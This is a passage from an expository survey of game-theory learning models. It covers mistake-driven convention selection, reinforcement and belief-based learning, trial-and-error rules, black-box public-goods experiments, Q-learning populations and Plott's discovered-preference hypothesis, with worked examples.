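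Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this. For any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, and however mistakes affect play, one can choose small mistake probabilities, varying with the situation, that keep the population as close to that outcome as one likes. The theory's sharp predictions therefore depend on the assumption that mistakes become rare at the same rate in every situation.

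One reply is that mistakes probably follow some pattern. Lawrence Blume showed that if their probability depends only on the difference between the payoffs of the two strategies, the risk-dominant convention is again the one selected in the long run. A lone hard worker loses 3 and a lone slacker loses 2, so people would make fewer mistakes when everyone else is slacking, which further favours low effort. But Bergin and Lipman's dissatisfied workers experiment for the sake of a better convention later, and a rule based on this week's payoffs leaves out that motive.

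Another reply is that on the circle, even if hard workers err with probability *ε*², the two mistakes needed to end high effort are together only as unlikely as four ordinary ones, while ending low effort among 100 workers still takes at least 50 ordinary mistakes. Weidenholzer reports an argument by In Ho Lee, Adam Szeidl and Akos Valentinyi that if a strategy can spread from a small cluster, the details of the mistakes hardly matter in a large enough population.

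Youngse Kim and Adam Wong found a different weakness: adding an option nobody would want can change the prediction. Suppose workers can also sabotage the team. A saboteur always does worse than she would by working or slacking, so sabotage is strictly dominated. She costs each hard worker she meets 300 and each slacker 600. If 100 workers are slacking and one sabotages by mistake, high effort becomes the best reply for the others because it halves the damage. One mistake is now enough to move the group away from low effort, instead of 60. The payoffs are contrived, but the example shows that a prediction may depend on options a theorist left out because no sensible player would choose them. Weidenholzer has shown that the risk-dominant convention survives such additions on a large enough circle.

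### Mistakes in the laboratory

Lim and Neary studied how people depart from best replies. They ran 12 sessions, each with 20 people who chose between two symbols in 200 rounds and earned money for matching one another. In one version of the game, 11 people earned 57 points for each match on the first symbol and 43 on the second, and the other 9 earned 33 and 67. Each person's payoff was the average over everyone else in the session. After each round, people saw how many had chosen each symbol but not who had chosen which.

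On average, 7.6 percent of choices were not best replies to the previous round, and this rate fell over time. These departures were enough to move the group between equilibria at least 5 times in every session, and 27 times in one of them, so a group of this size did not need trillions of years to switch.

Someone who departed from the best reply in one round did so again in the next about half of the time, compared with 3 or 4 percent for everyone else, so the departures were not the independent slips that Kandori, Mailath and Rob had assumed. Depending on the version of the game, people departed between 1 and 9 percent of the time when the best reply was their own group's favourite symbol, and between 13 and 79 percent of the time when it was the other group's. Some said afterwards that they had meant to signal that they were unhappy with the current state. This is close to the deliberate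 experimentation by dissatisfied players that Bergin and Lipman had in mind, and it suggests that their objection applies to real people.

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) found that 96 percent of decisions in coordination games on networks were best replies. People departed from best replies less often when doing so lowered their payoff more, as Blume's reply to Bergin and Lipman requires. Mäs and Nax found little sign that departures cluster in time, but some people departed more than others, and the patterns partly resembled trial and error.

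The two studies disagree about how the payoff people lose by departing from the best reply affects how often they depart. Lim and Neary found that the rate of departure varied with the payoff from the best reply, but not with the payoff from the departure. They point out that their design could measure the effect of the loss more finely, because each of their conditions had 80 payoff levels, while half of Mäs and Nax's had only six. Mäs and Nax's participants also knew neither the network's structure nor other people's payoffs, so they may have been exploring, while Lim and Neary's participants understood the conflict between the groups and may have been trying to win it.

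Some departures may occur because players make small errors in working out what an option is worth to them, even with the payoff function in front of them. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* estimates from an experiment that such errors account for about half of the noise in strategic behaviour.

However they arise, rare departures seem to affect groups as well as individuals. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions*, Mäs and Helbing report two experiments in which 96 percent of decisions fitted a theory without randomness. They found that allowing for the other 4 percent improved predictions of how the groups behaved.

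### Coordination when mistakes never die out

If people err in 4 to 8 percent of their choices, a model in which mistakes become vanishingly rare describes them poorly. Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality*, keep the error rate above zero and ask which networks coordinate best. Their players decide whether to attempt a joint task of difficulty *θ*. A player who attempts it gets 1 − *θ* for each neighbour who also does and −*θ* for each who doesn't. A player who stays out gets 0. With *θ* at 0.6, the game has the same threshold as the stag hunt. Players reconsider one at a time, using the same formula as in Couto and colleagues' model, where *β* is a player's sensitivity to payoffs.

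Such a population usually coordinates on the risk-dominant outcome, in which everybody attempts the task if *θ* is below 1/2 and nobody does if it is above. Wang and colleagues proved that perfect coordination on that outcome becomes more likely as *β* rises and as the network gains links. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, doubling that number roughly halves the *β* needed for coordination. For a given number of links in a large population, the best network for coordination spreads them evenly.

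A single player's choice shows why links help. If she has *K* neighbours and none of them attempts the task, attempting it lowers her payoff by 0.6*K*, and she does so by mistake with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.6*Kβ*)). With *β* at 2, that is 8 percent for two neighbours and 0.8 percent for four. The mistake becomes rarer because payoffs add up over neighbours, so she loses more payoff by making it when she has more of them. If she received the average payoff instead, as in the circle, extra neighbours would not make this mistake any less likely.

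More links thus make an existing convention steadier, but a population in which everyone deals with everyone else can take trillions of years to leave a bad one. When *θ* is above 1/2, extra links make players coordinate more reliably on not attempting the task.

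## From 1995: learning from one's own payoffs alone

In most of the models with rare mistakes, players know their payoff functions and see something of what others do. A commuter choosing a route to work may not know which routes other people took or how they affect her journey. Each morning she learns only how long her own trip took. Psychologists had studied learning from results since the 1890s. In the 1990s economists asked whether such learning could explain how people play games, and later whether players who see only their own realised payoffs could find a Nash equilibrium.

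### Reinforcement

In *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, Roth and Erev (1995) gave each player a number, called a propensity, for every strategy. The player chooses each strategy with a probability equal to its propensity divided by the sum of all her propensities. After each round, she adds her payoff to the propensity of the strategy she used.

Suppose Sheila starts the stag hunt with a propensity of 10 for high effort and 10 for low effort, so she is equally likely to choose either. She and Bruce both choose high effort, and she receives 5. Her propensities are now 15 and 10, so next time she chooses high effort with probability 15/25, or 60 percent. If she then chooses low effort and receives 3, her propensities become 15 and 13, and the probability of high effort falls to 15/28, or 54 percent.

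The rule reflects two findings from psychology. People and animals tend to repeat choices that turned out well (the law of effect), and their learning slows over time. Sheila's first payoff of 5 raised the probability of repeating her choice by ten percentage points. If both propensities had already reached 500, the same payoff would have raised it by only a quarter of a point.

Sheila does not need to know the payoff function, or even that Bruce exists, but she has to register each payoff as an amount with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every payoff would not change her preferences in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but it would change how she learns. With the original payoffs, a week of wasted effort adds nothing to either propensity, so the probability of high effort stays at 50 percent. With 10 added, the same week raises it to 20/30, or 67 percent, even though wasted effort is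 the worst possible result.

Roth and Erev compared the rule with experiments on three games in which one player should get almost everything if both are rational and care only about money:

- In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing.
- In the market game, nine buyers usually bid for a single object, which goes to the highest bidder.
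- In the "best shot" game, two people in turn decide how much of a shared good to provide. Both pay for what they provide, but only the larger amount counts. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the first person provides nothing and makes $3.70, while the second provides four units and makes $0.42.

People played ten rounds with changing partners. By the tenth round of the market game, about 40 to 70 percent of bids in each of four countries were at the highest feasible prices. In the best shot game, the equilibrium was the most common outcome by the tenth round. But ultimatum proposers did not approach the equilibrium. In the first round, their most common demand was half the money in every country. In the tenth, it was still half in the United States and Slovenia, but 60 percent in Israel, and in Japan both 55 and 60 percent were common.

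The same learning rule reproduced all three patterns, and the size of the payoffs explains why. In a simplified ultimatum game over 10 units, a responder who accepts a demand for 9 adds only 1 to the propensity of that plan, so she is slow to learn to accept such demands. A proposer who asks for 9 and is refused adds nothing, while one who asks for 5 and succeeds adds 5. Proposers therefore lower their demands before responders learn to accept high ones. When Roth and Erev started the simulations from the propensities people showed in each country's first round, the results for the simulated countries diverged much as the real ones had.

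In the best shot game, people who knew both players' payoffs reached the equilibrium faster than people who knew only their own. The rule does not use the other player's payoffs, so it could explain this difference only if the two groups began with different propensities.

Roth and Erev also tried variants of the rule. One drops any strategy whose probability falls below 1 percent. Another gives 5 or 10 percent of each payoff to neighbouring strategies, so that a player who succeeds by demanding 7 becomes slightly more likely to try 6 or 8. A third adds forgetting by shrinking every propensity by 0.1 percent each round. The variants have different limits, but their predictions differed only in the ultimatum game, and only after a very long time. Roth and Erev therefore thought that theorists should pay more attention to the "intermediate term", when learning has begun to slow but has not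 finished. They compared this to a coast, which time and tide may eventually turn into a sandy beach, but where the difference between granite and sandstone explains the location of the cliffs until then.

### From one player's habits to the replicator dynamic

*Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) connected this kind of learning with evolution, using a rule that Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s and John Cross later adapted. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After each round, the player raises the probability of the action she used by a step size *α* times the payoff times the gap between that probability and 1. The probabilities of the other actions all shrink by the same proportion.

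Dividing the stag hunt's payoffs by 5 turns them into 1, 0.6 and 0. Let *x* be the probability that Sheila works hard and *y* the probability that Bruce does. If she works hard, she gets *y* on average, and her probability rises by *α* × *y* × (1 − *x*). If she slacks, she gets 0.6, and it falls by *α* × 0.6 × *x*. She works hard with probability *x* and slacks with probability 1 − *x*, so the average change is

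*α* × *x*(1 − *x*)(*y* − 0.6).

Apart from *α*, this is the replicator dynamic, with a probability in one person's mind replacing a share of a population. Börgers and Sarin say this gives evolutionary game theory a "non-biological interpretation". It also avoids a difficulty with copying, because Sheila compares only her own payoffs.

The equation describes the average change, but a real learner's path depends on chance. As *α* shrinks and the number of rounds per unit of time grows to compensate, the path approaches the equation's solution. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) states that this holds over any fixed, finite stretch of time. This does not guarantee that learning and the replicator dynamic end up in the same place.

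Cross's rule and the replicator dynamic can lead to very different outcomes because, as *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) points out, a player who uses Cross's rule never changes again once a probability reaches 0 or 1. Suppose Bruce always works hard, *α* is 1/2, and Sheila starts at fifty-fifty. Each week she slacks, she gets 0.6 and her probability of working hard falls by 30 percent. The chance that she slacks every week forever is about 13 percent, even though working hard just once would have given her a payoff of 5. Under the replicator dynamic, she would be certain to end up working hard.

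Roth and Erev's learner escapes this trap because her steps shrink as her propensities grow. If both propensities start at 10, she still works hard with probability 10/320, or 3 percent, after 100 weeks of slacking. The fixed-step learner's probability has by then fallen below one in a million billion. Hopkins and Posch (2003), in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the average change under Roth and Erev's rule is the replicator dynamic divided by the player's total propensity. They proved that if every strategy starts with a positive propensity and payoffs are always positive, play has no chance of settling at a rest point of the replicator dynamic that is not a Nash equilibrium.

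Hopkins and Posch found that earlier proofs of this result relied on theorems that do not apply when a player uses only one action. They also discuss a closely related rule by W. Brian Arthur, which rescales the propensities so that their total grows by a fixed amount *C* per round. If one action always pays 2 and the other always pays 1, players using Arthur's rule can settle on the worse action when *C* is below 1, but not when *C* is larger than every payoff.

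Statisticians had reached the same rule while designing clinical trials. In their scheme, a doctor draws a ball from an urn to choose each patient's treatment, and adds another ball of that type if the treatment succeeds. In the long run, only the treatment with the highest success rate remains in use.

### Adding what the other strategy would have paid

A reinforcement learner ignores information that many players have. Suppose Sheila works hard while Bruce slacks, and she receives 0. Under Roth and Erev's rule, her propensities stay the same, even if she can see that slacking would have given her 3. In fictitious play, by contrast, a player gives the payoffs she would have received from her other strategies as much weight as the payoff she received.

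Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience‐weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, combined the two. Each strategy has an "attraction" *A*, and strategies with larger attractions are more likely to be chosen. After a round, the player finds what each strategy paid, or would have paid, against what the others did. She counts this payoff in full for the strategy she used and multiplies it by a number *δ* for the others. The new attraction is

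(*φ* × old *N* × old *A* + weighted payoff) / new *N*.

Here *φ* sets how fast old attractions fade, and *N* measures accumulated experience. The new *N* is *ρ* times the old *N*, plus 1.

If *δ* and *ρ* are both 0, *N* stays at 1, and the player simply adds up the payoffs she has received, as in reinforcement learning. If *δ* is 1 and *ρ* equals *φ*, attractions become averages of what each strategy would have earned against the opponent's record. These are the expected payoffs that a fictitious player calculates, with recent rounds counting for more if *φ* is below 1. The table shows what Sheila adds for each strategy in the two situations where the models differ most:

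| What happened | *δ* = 0 (reinforcement) | *δ* = 1/2 | *δ* = 1 (beliefs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheila works hard, Bruce slacks | high 0, low 0 | high 0, low 1.5 | high 0, low 3 |
| Sheila slacks, Bruce works hard | high 0, low 3 | high 2.5, low 3 | high 5, low 3 |

Camerer and Ho estimated these numbers from part of the data in three sets of experiments and used them to predict the rest. The estimates of *δ* were generally around 0.5, so people seemed to give payoffs they had missed about half the weight of payoffs they received. The combined model generally fitted better than reinforcement or beliefs alone, although belief models did better in some games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. If *δ* is above 0, the player must know what her other strategies would have earned, which she cannot learn just from the payoffs she receives.

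### Telling the models apart

These models describe behaviour better than equilibrium does in some experiments, but it is harder to say which one people follow. Feltovich (2000), in *Reinforcement‐based vs. Belief‐based Learning Models in Experimental Asymmetric‐information Games*, ran a new experiment in which some players knew more than others. Reinforcement-based and belief-based models made similar predictions for it, with play cycling around the Nash equilibrium.

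The stag hunt shows why the models often agree. If both workers work hard, Sheila adds 5 to high effort and 3*δ* to low effort. If both slack, she adds 3 to low effort and nothing to high effort. In both cases, she becomes more inclined to repeat her choice for every *δ* between 0 and 1. Only rounds in which the workers fail to coordinate distinguish the models, and those become rare once the pair settles down.

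In *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, Salmon (2001) simulated experiments with players whose learning rules were known, then applied four statistical methods that researchers use to identify people's rules. With all four, it was difficult to tell which rule had produced the data. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that people learn the way a model describes, and this also applies to Camerer and Ho's estimate of 0.5.

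In a later study, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon collected a different kind of data to get round the problem. The results supported the idea that people change their decision rule as they gain experience. If they do, a model that assumes one rule throughout may fit reasonably well on average without describing any individual.

### Reaching equilibrium without knowing there is an opponent

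The models so far are meant to describe people. In separate work, researchers have asked whether any rule based only on a player's own payoffs can lead to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or nearly every game. Such rules are now usually called completely uncoupled, because the player uses neither the others' payoffs nor their actions.

Foster and Young (2006), in *Regret Testing*, found one for all two-player games with finitely many strategies. They describe it with hats and a telephone. A player owns many hats, each holding the same number of tickets with an action written on each. In every period of a long day, she draws a ticket from her current hat, plays the action on it and puts it back. Now and then the telephone rings, and during the call she picks actions at random instead. In the evening, she compares her average payoff when she wasn't on the telephone with the average for each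 action she tried during calls. If some action did clearly better, she picks a new hat, which could be any of them. Otherwise she keeps her current one.

In the lunch game, suppose Bruce spends the day at restaurant B, and half of Sheila's tickets say A and half say B. She averages about 1 when she is off the telephone and about 2 when she is on it and happens to choose B, so she changes hats. If every ticket says B, no action does better, so she keeps her hat.

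Foster and Young proved that players eventually spend almost all their time close to an equilibrium, which may be a mixed one, if they tolerate only small regrets, rarely experiment, can mix their actions in fine enough proportions and gather enough data before each review of their strategies. They find an equilibrium by random search, and inertia keeps them there. Neither player can tell that they have reached one, so they may leave it again, but leaving takes much longer than getting there.

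The search may still take a very long time. With ten tickets to a hat, there are 11 possible hats for two actions and 92,378 for ten, and both players must hold suitable hats at the same time. Foster and Young did not intend the rule as a literal description of behaviour.

### Four moods

In *Learning by Trial and Error* (working paper 2008, journal version 2009), Young proposed a rule that needs no averages. The rule treats two kinds of mistake differently. A player may try something new that turns out no better, or she may keep her old choice while someone else's change makes it worse.

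Each player remembers a benchmark action and a benchmark payoff, roughly what she usually does and what she expects from it. She is also in one of four moods. A content player usually repeats her benchmark action, but with a small probability *ε* she experiments with another. Hopeful and watchful players repeat the benchmark action to see whether a change in payoff lasts. A discontent player chooses at random. The table shows what happens next, depending on how the payoff compares with the benchmark:

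| Mood and action | Payoff higher | Payoff the same | Payoff lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, experimenting | Content, with the new action and payoff as benchmarks | Content | Content |
| Content, not experimenting | Hopeful | Content | Watchful |
| Hopeful | Content, with the new payoff as benchmark | Content | Watchful |
| Watchful | Hopeful | Content | Discontent |
| Discontent | Content with some probability | Content with some probability | Content with some probability |

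In the first four rows, a player keeps her old benchmarks unless the table mentions new ones. When a discontent player becomes content, the action she has just taken and the payoff she received become her benchmarks. If she stays discontent, she keeps the old ones. The probability of becoming content may rise with the new payoff and fall with the old benchmark payoff, but the proof requires only that it stay strictly between zero and one.

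A player who follows this rule has to recognise whether one payoff is higher than, lower than or equal to another. Unlike Roth and Erev's learner, she doesn't need a payoff scale or a zero point.

### One experiment to leave a bad state, two to leave an equilibrium

Suppose Sheila is content at restaurant A and Bruce is content at B, and both expect a payoff of 0 because they never meet. One day Sheila experiments with B, and each gets 2. She makes B her benchmark action and 2 her benchmark payoff. Bruce's payoff rose without his trying anything new, so he becomes hopeful. When he gets 2 again the next day, he becomes content with 2 as his benchmark, and the two have reached an equilibrium after one experiment.

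Now suppose both are content at A and expect 1. If Sheila tries B, both get 0. She goes back to A, and Bruce becomes watchful. The next day both get 1 again, and he is content. A single experiment has changed nothing for good. Two experiments in a row can upset the equilibrium, as in this example:

| Day | Sheila | Bruce | Each gets | Sheila's mood afterwards | Bruce's mood afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
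| 1 | B (experiment) | A | 0 | Content | Watchful |
| 2 | B (experiment) | A | 0 | Content | Discontent |
| 3 | A | B (random) | 0 | Watchful | Discontent |
| 4 | A | B (random) | 0 | Discontent | Discontent |
| 5 | B (random) | B (random) | 2 | Content | Content |

If each experiments once in 100 days, one of them will end the mismatch after about 50 days on average. They leave the equilibrium at A only if both experiment on the same day or one experiments two days running, which happens about once in 3,300 days.

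Young's theorem generalises this to games that have at least one pure Nash equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomises, and in which every group of players can always affect the payoff of somebody outside the group. Young calls the second property interdependence. If all the players use the rule and experiment rarely enough, they will play a pure Nash equilibrium for any chosen share of the time short of 100%.

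The proof uses the counting method from Young's earlier work on conventions, but counts experiments instead of mistakes. Out of equilibrium, some player can gain by changing her action, so one experiment, with a probability of order *ε*, is enough to change her benchmarks. In equilibrium nobody can gain by changing her action alone, so a single experimenter goes back to her old action and the others recover a round later. A lasting change therefore takes at least two experiments close together, with a probability of order *ε*². As *ε* shrinks, the players spend a growing share of their time in equilibrium.

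Young still has to show that a series of single experiments can lead from any other state to an equilibrium. If nobody loses from the experiments, benchmark payoffs keep rising, which they cannot do for ever. If somebody does lose, she becomes discontent and starts choosing at random. Interdependence guarantees that discontent players can affect somebody who is still content. If they lower her payoff for two rounds, she becomes discontent too. If they can only raise it, they may do so for two rounds, until she expects more, and then return to what they were doing. She is then discontent with the payoff that used to satisfy her. Young compares this to the story of a rabbi who tells an unhappy peasant to keep a goat in the house. When the rabbi lets the peasant remove the goat, the peasant is delighted with the house as it was before. Once everyone is discontent, they may hit on an equilibrium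 by chance and become content together.

The stag hunt is not interdependent, because Sheila gets 3 while slacking whatever Bruce does, so he cannot then make her watchful or hopeful. But Young proved that the condition is unnecessary with only two players, so the rule still leads them to an equilibrium. With three players, the rule can fail without interdependence. For example, suppose a manager on a fixed salary decides whether Bruce and Sheila play the coin-matching game or the lunch game. The manager's pay never changes, so if he starts out content with the first option, he will never settle on the second. Bruce and Sheila then never reach a pure equilibrium, although the lunch game has two.

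The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will favour. In the lunch game, two experiments are enough for the players to leave either restaurant, because two in a row by one player can make the other discontent. In the stag hunt, two are also enough for them to leave either high or low effort. So the players will spend some of their time at the worse equilibrium, however rarely they experiment.

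The theorem also does not cover games such as coin-matching, whose only equilibrium is mixed. Young thought an extension possible but less simple, because players who randomise get different payoffs from round to round and could mistake bad luck for a real change. Payoffs also vary by chance in most real situations, so a player who reacted to every small fall would often become discontent for no reason. Young therefore has players ignore changes below a certain size, which leads them to equilibria that are only approximate.

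### Inside a black box

Nax, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2016), in *Learning in a black box*, tested whether people search in the way such rules assume. They had 236 people make 80 decisions each. In every round, a player received 40 coins and could contribute any number of them. A computer put players in new groups of four each round, multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 or 6.4 and shared the result equally, but players in the main condition didn't know this. With the low multiplier, a player gets back 0.4 coins for every coin she contributes, so she does best by contributing nothing. With the high multiplier, she gets back 1.6, so she does best by contributing everything.

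Everybody played 20 rounds at each rate in the "black box" condition and another 20 in either the "standard" or the "enhanced" condition, in varying order. In the black box condition, players knew only that a mathematical function with a random component would determine how many coins they got out for those they put in. In the standard condition, they knew the rules and saw their group's contributions. In the enhanced condition, they also saw the other members' payoffs.

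Nax and colleagues looked for five patterns. The table shows the results for people who played the black box before they had seen the rules:

| Pattern | After payoffs held steady or rose | After payoffs fell |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia: kept the same contribution | 33% | 23% |
| Breadth: average size of a change | 9.2 coins | 11.4 coins |
| Volatility: standard deviation of changes | 13.6 coins | 15.6 coins |
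| Reversion: went back to the earlier contribution after a change | 8% | 21% |
| Direction: next change after raising the contribution | −1.6 coins | −6.5 coins |
| Direction: next change after lowering it | +2.5 coins | +5.5 coins |

All five patterns were statistically significant, and they all appeared, sometimes more weakly, among people who knew the rules too. People searched more widely after a loss, as Young's discontent players do, and reversed changes that had not raised their payoffs, as his content players do.

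The experiment tested parts of the rule, though, not the whole rule. A content player in Young's theorem hardly ever experiments, but participants in the black box changed their contribution two thirds of the time even after a good result. That may be sensible with only 20 rounds to learn in, but there is no reason to expect players who search so often to spend most of their time in equilibrium.

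Contributions fell gradually towards zero at the low rate. At the high rate, some people learned to contribute everything and others did not. Contributing all 40 coins instead of none costs a player 24 coins at the low rate and earns her 24 at the high rate, but the other three members' contributions can change her payoff by up to 48 coins at the low rate and up to 192 at the high rate. The effect of her own choice is therefore much harder to detect at the high rate. Nax and colleagues mention this kind of variability as one possible explanation for why learning was harder there.

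### Confusion or generosity

In ordinary experiments of this kind, where everybody knows the rules, people usually begin by contributing around half of their money and then contribute less and less. Many economists attribute the decline to "conditional cooperation", meaning that people are willing to contribute if others do but stop when they see that some don't.

Burton-Chellew and West (2022), in *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games*, offer the alternative explanation that many people don't understand the game at first and gradually learn that contributing loses money. They use the black box to show how people learn this without social motives, since nobody can be generous or resentful towards a mathematical function. In the first experiment with the method, contributions in the black box began at 40 to 50 percent and fell to about 15 percent by the last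 round, much as they did among people who knew the rules.

If learning is responsible for the decline, contributions should fall more slowly when it is harder for people to detect the effect of their own choices. Burton-Chellew and West tested this by varying the size of the group and the return on each coin, with 20 coins per round and 16 rounds. To check that people were not influencing one another's learning, they repeated the experiment with computers that contributed at random in place of the other members. The income-maximising contribution was zero in every case:

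| Group size | Return to the contributor per coin | Loss from contributing all 20 | Most the others can add to her payoff | Average in last round, with people | Average in last round, with computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 | 12 | 16 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 4 | 32 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 12 | 0.4 | 12 | 88 | 10.3 | 9.7 |

People learned quickly when their own choice had a large effect compared with the others' choices. When it did not, they barely learned in 16 rounds. In 40-round games with computers, the final average fell to 6.2 coins in the second case and 5.4 in the third. Burton-Chellew and West also report a comparison of 237 published games, in which contributions declined more slowly when groups were larger or the return per coin was higher.

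A defender of conditional cooperation can reply that two groups may behave alike on average for different reasons. The black box removes people's knowledge of the rules as well as their concern for others, so it cannot show that people who know the rules are confused. Burton-Chellew and West accept that the similarity does not prove their explanation, but they think it puts the burden of proof on the other side, which has to treat the resemblance as a coincidence.

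Games where contributing everything is best for everybody provide a sharper test, because neither selfish nor generous people have a reason to hold back. Many still hold back at first, which suggests confusion. But a person who wants to do better than her group might also hold back, because at the high rate in Nax and colleagues' experiment, each coin she keeps costs her 0.6 and every other member 1.6.

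Most experiments show players both what the others contributed and what they themselves earned. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two. With 616 participants in Switzerland, they concluded that learning from payoffs mattered more than responses to other people. This is better evidence than similar averages, because the players were in a social game and only the information varied. However, in an earlier analysis that Burton-Chellew and West summarise, people who could see the others' contributions did respond to them, but only if they could not also see the others' payoffs.

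### Q-learning in populations

Since about 2020, many studies have given the players of evolutionary games a learning method from computer science called Q-learning. The player keeps a table with one number, a Q-value, for each action in each situation she can recognise. The number estimates how much she will earn from then on if she takes that action there. She usually picks the action with the higher value and occasionally explores at random. After each round, the new value is

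(1 − *α*) × old value + *α* × (payoff + *γ* × best value in the new situation),

where *α* is the learning rate and *γ* sets how much she cares about the future.

Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, placed 2,500 such players on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with 1 to 12 neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. When only one player defects, the defector gets 1.1 and the cooperator gets −0.1. A player's situation is the number of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, so she sees slightly more than her own payoff.

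Suppose she defects while two of her three neighbours cooperate, so her average payoff is 0.73. The study sets *α* at 0.1 and *γ* at 0.9. If her old value is 5 and the best value in her new situation is 6, the new value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (0.73 + 0.9 × 6), or about 5.1. Most of this comes from her earlier estimates of future payoffs, and only about 0.07 from the payoff she has just received.

Cooperation was most common with three neighbours on the grid. With one neighbour, players almost always defected. With twelve, a player who cooperated usually went back to defecting after one round. Ku and colleagues attribute the decline to players having more values to learn. A player with three neighbours has 8 and a player with twelve has 26, many of them for situations that rarely occur. But adding neighbours also changes how many people a player plays with and how much each of them affects the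 player's payoff, so the study does not isolate the effect of information.

In models based on copying, when some players have many more neighbours than others, the well-connected players usually sustain cooperation. Among Ku and colleagues' Q-learners, well-connected players hardly cooperated at all, and players with four neighbours cooperated most. Players were also more inclined to cooperate when more of their neighbours did. Learners with no concern for anyone else can therefore look like conditional cooperators, which complicates both sides of the argument about public goods.

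In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that two Q-learners playing the prisoner's dilemma against each other cooperate most if they learn slowly and give weight to future payoffs, and that they sustain cooperation with win-stay, lose-shift. The review presents reinforcement learning as a way to explain what copying cannot, citing experiments in which copying accounts for about 62 percent of people's choices of strategy.

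Other researchers have extended Börgers and Sarin's result to Q-learning, and *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that exploration can change which equilibria are stable. The study itself finds that exploration can stabilize learning and encourage cooperation in games where the players' actions also change the situation they face next.

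Q-learning is far from an established account of how people learn in games. Ku and colleagues ran each simulation for two million rounds, which would take a person nearly four years at one round per minute without a break. Participants in the black-box experiment made 80 decisions in about an hour. Roth and Erev's point about the intermediate term applies here too, since people will never play long enough to go through most of the learning these results depend on.

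## Since the 1990s: preferences learned by choosing and preferences shaped by selection

Almost every model described so far fixes the payoffs before play begins, but the models differ in how much players must know about those payoffs. One-shot reasoning and fictitious play require the most knowledge, and inherited strategies require none. In the table, Schlag's rule stands for imitation and Roth and Erev's for reinforcement:

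| Must the player know... | Her own ranking of outcomes? | Her own payoff function? | Her own realised payoffs? | Others' actions or payoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot reasoning | Yes, and how strongly she prefers each outcome | Yes | No, the game is already over | Usually their payoffs, and that they are rational |
| Fictitious play | Yes, and how strongly | Yes | No | Their actions |
| Imitation | Only which of two results is better, and by how much | No | Yes | One other person's action and payoff |
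| Reinforcement | Not in advance | No | Yes, as amounts | No |
| Inherited strategies | No | No | No | No |

Learning models let players discover their preferences late, but they assume that those preferences exist from the start. A reinforcement learner may not be able to say beforehand that she prefers a team success to a quiet week. But if her propensity to repeat an action grows by 5 after a success and by 3 after a quiet week, she already responds more strongly to the success.

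### People who have to find out what they want

The economist Charles Plott defended a similar view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His "discovered preference hypothesis" holds that each person has coherent preferences but may not act on them at first. According to Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Plott saw rationality as a "process of discovery". Biases may sway people facing an unfamiliar task, but with enough incentive and experience they make considered choices that reflect stable preferences.

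Plott described three stages. People begin with impulsive, short-sighted choices. With practice and feedback, they learn to choose what suits them. Finally, they take into account that other people are becoming rational too, which is where the reasoning of classical game theory starts to apply.

The hypothesis helped to explain a puzzle that Plott had noticed a decade earlier. Rational choice theory worked well in many experimental markets, but Plott conceded in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets* that direct tests could reject it. He thought economists kept it because no alternative accomplished so much. If people need practice to discover their preferences, the theory can fail when they answer an unfamiliar question once and succeed when they trade repeatedly.

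The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott's approach used psychology only to explain mistakes and treated rational choice as needing no explanation. He compared this with studying optical illusions while taking accurate vision for granted. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur to judge distance, and the same cue helps them judge correctly on clear days. Similarly, a theory of learning should explain how practice produces consistent choices as well as why beginners make inconsistent ones.

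### Does practice remove the inconsistencies?

Much of the dispute concerned the independence axiom, one of the assumptions behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs. In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine choosing between 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent chose the certain 3,000. They also asked people to choose between a 25 percent chance of 3,000 and a 20 percent chance of 4,000. This time, 65 percent chose the chance of 4,000.

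No single set of payoffs fits both of these choices. Let 4,000 be worth 1 to the person choosing and getting nothing be worth 0. If she prefers a certain 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, then 3,000 must be worth more than 0.8. If she prefers a 20 percent chance of 4,000 to a 25 percent chance of 3,000, then 0.2 must be more than a quarter of what 3,000 is worth, so 3,000 must be worth less than 0.8. Economists call this pattern the common ratio effect, because both chances in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first.

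Harrison (1994), in *Expected Utility Theory and the Experimentalists*, called the evidence against expected utility theory "either uninformative or unconvincing" and argued that better experiments tended to support it. Plott's hypothesis offers a reason to agree, because questions about imaginary choices give people little incentive or opportunity to discover what they want.

The hypothesis is hard to test because people who make a series of choices may learn from the early ones, and their preferences are then hard to separate from the effects of learning. Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (2001), in *Discovered preferences and the experimental evidence of violations of expected utility theory*, therefore argued for experiments in which each person faces just one distinct choice for real. They reviewed tests of this kind and found the same violations of independence as in other studies, so Harrison's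 doubts about experimental design cannot explain the violations away. But people who make a single choice have little chance to practise, so a defender of Plott can still hope that practice would remove the violations.

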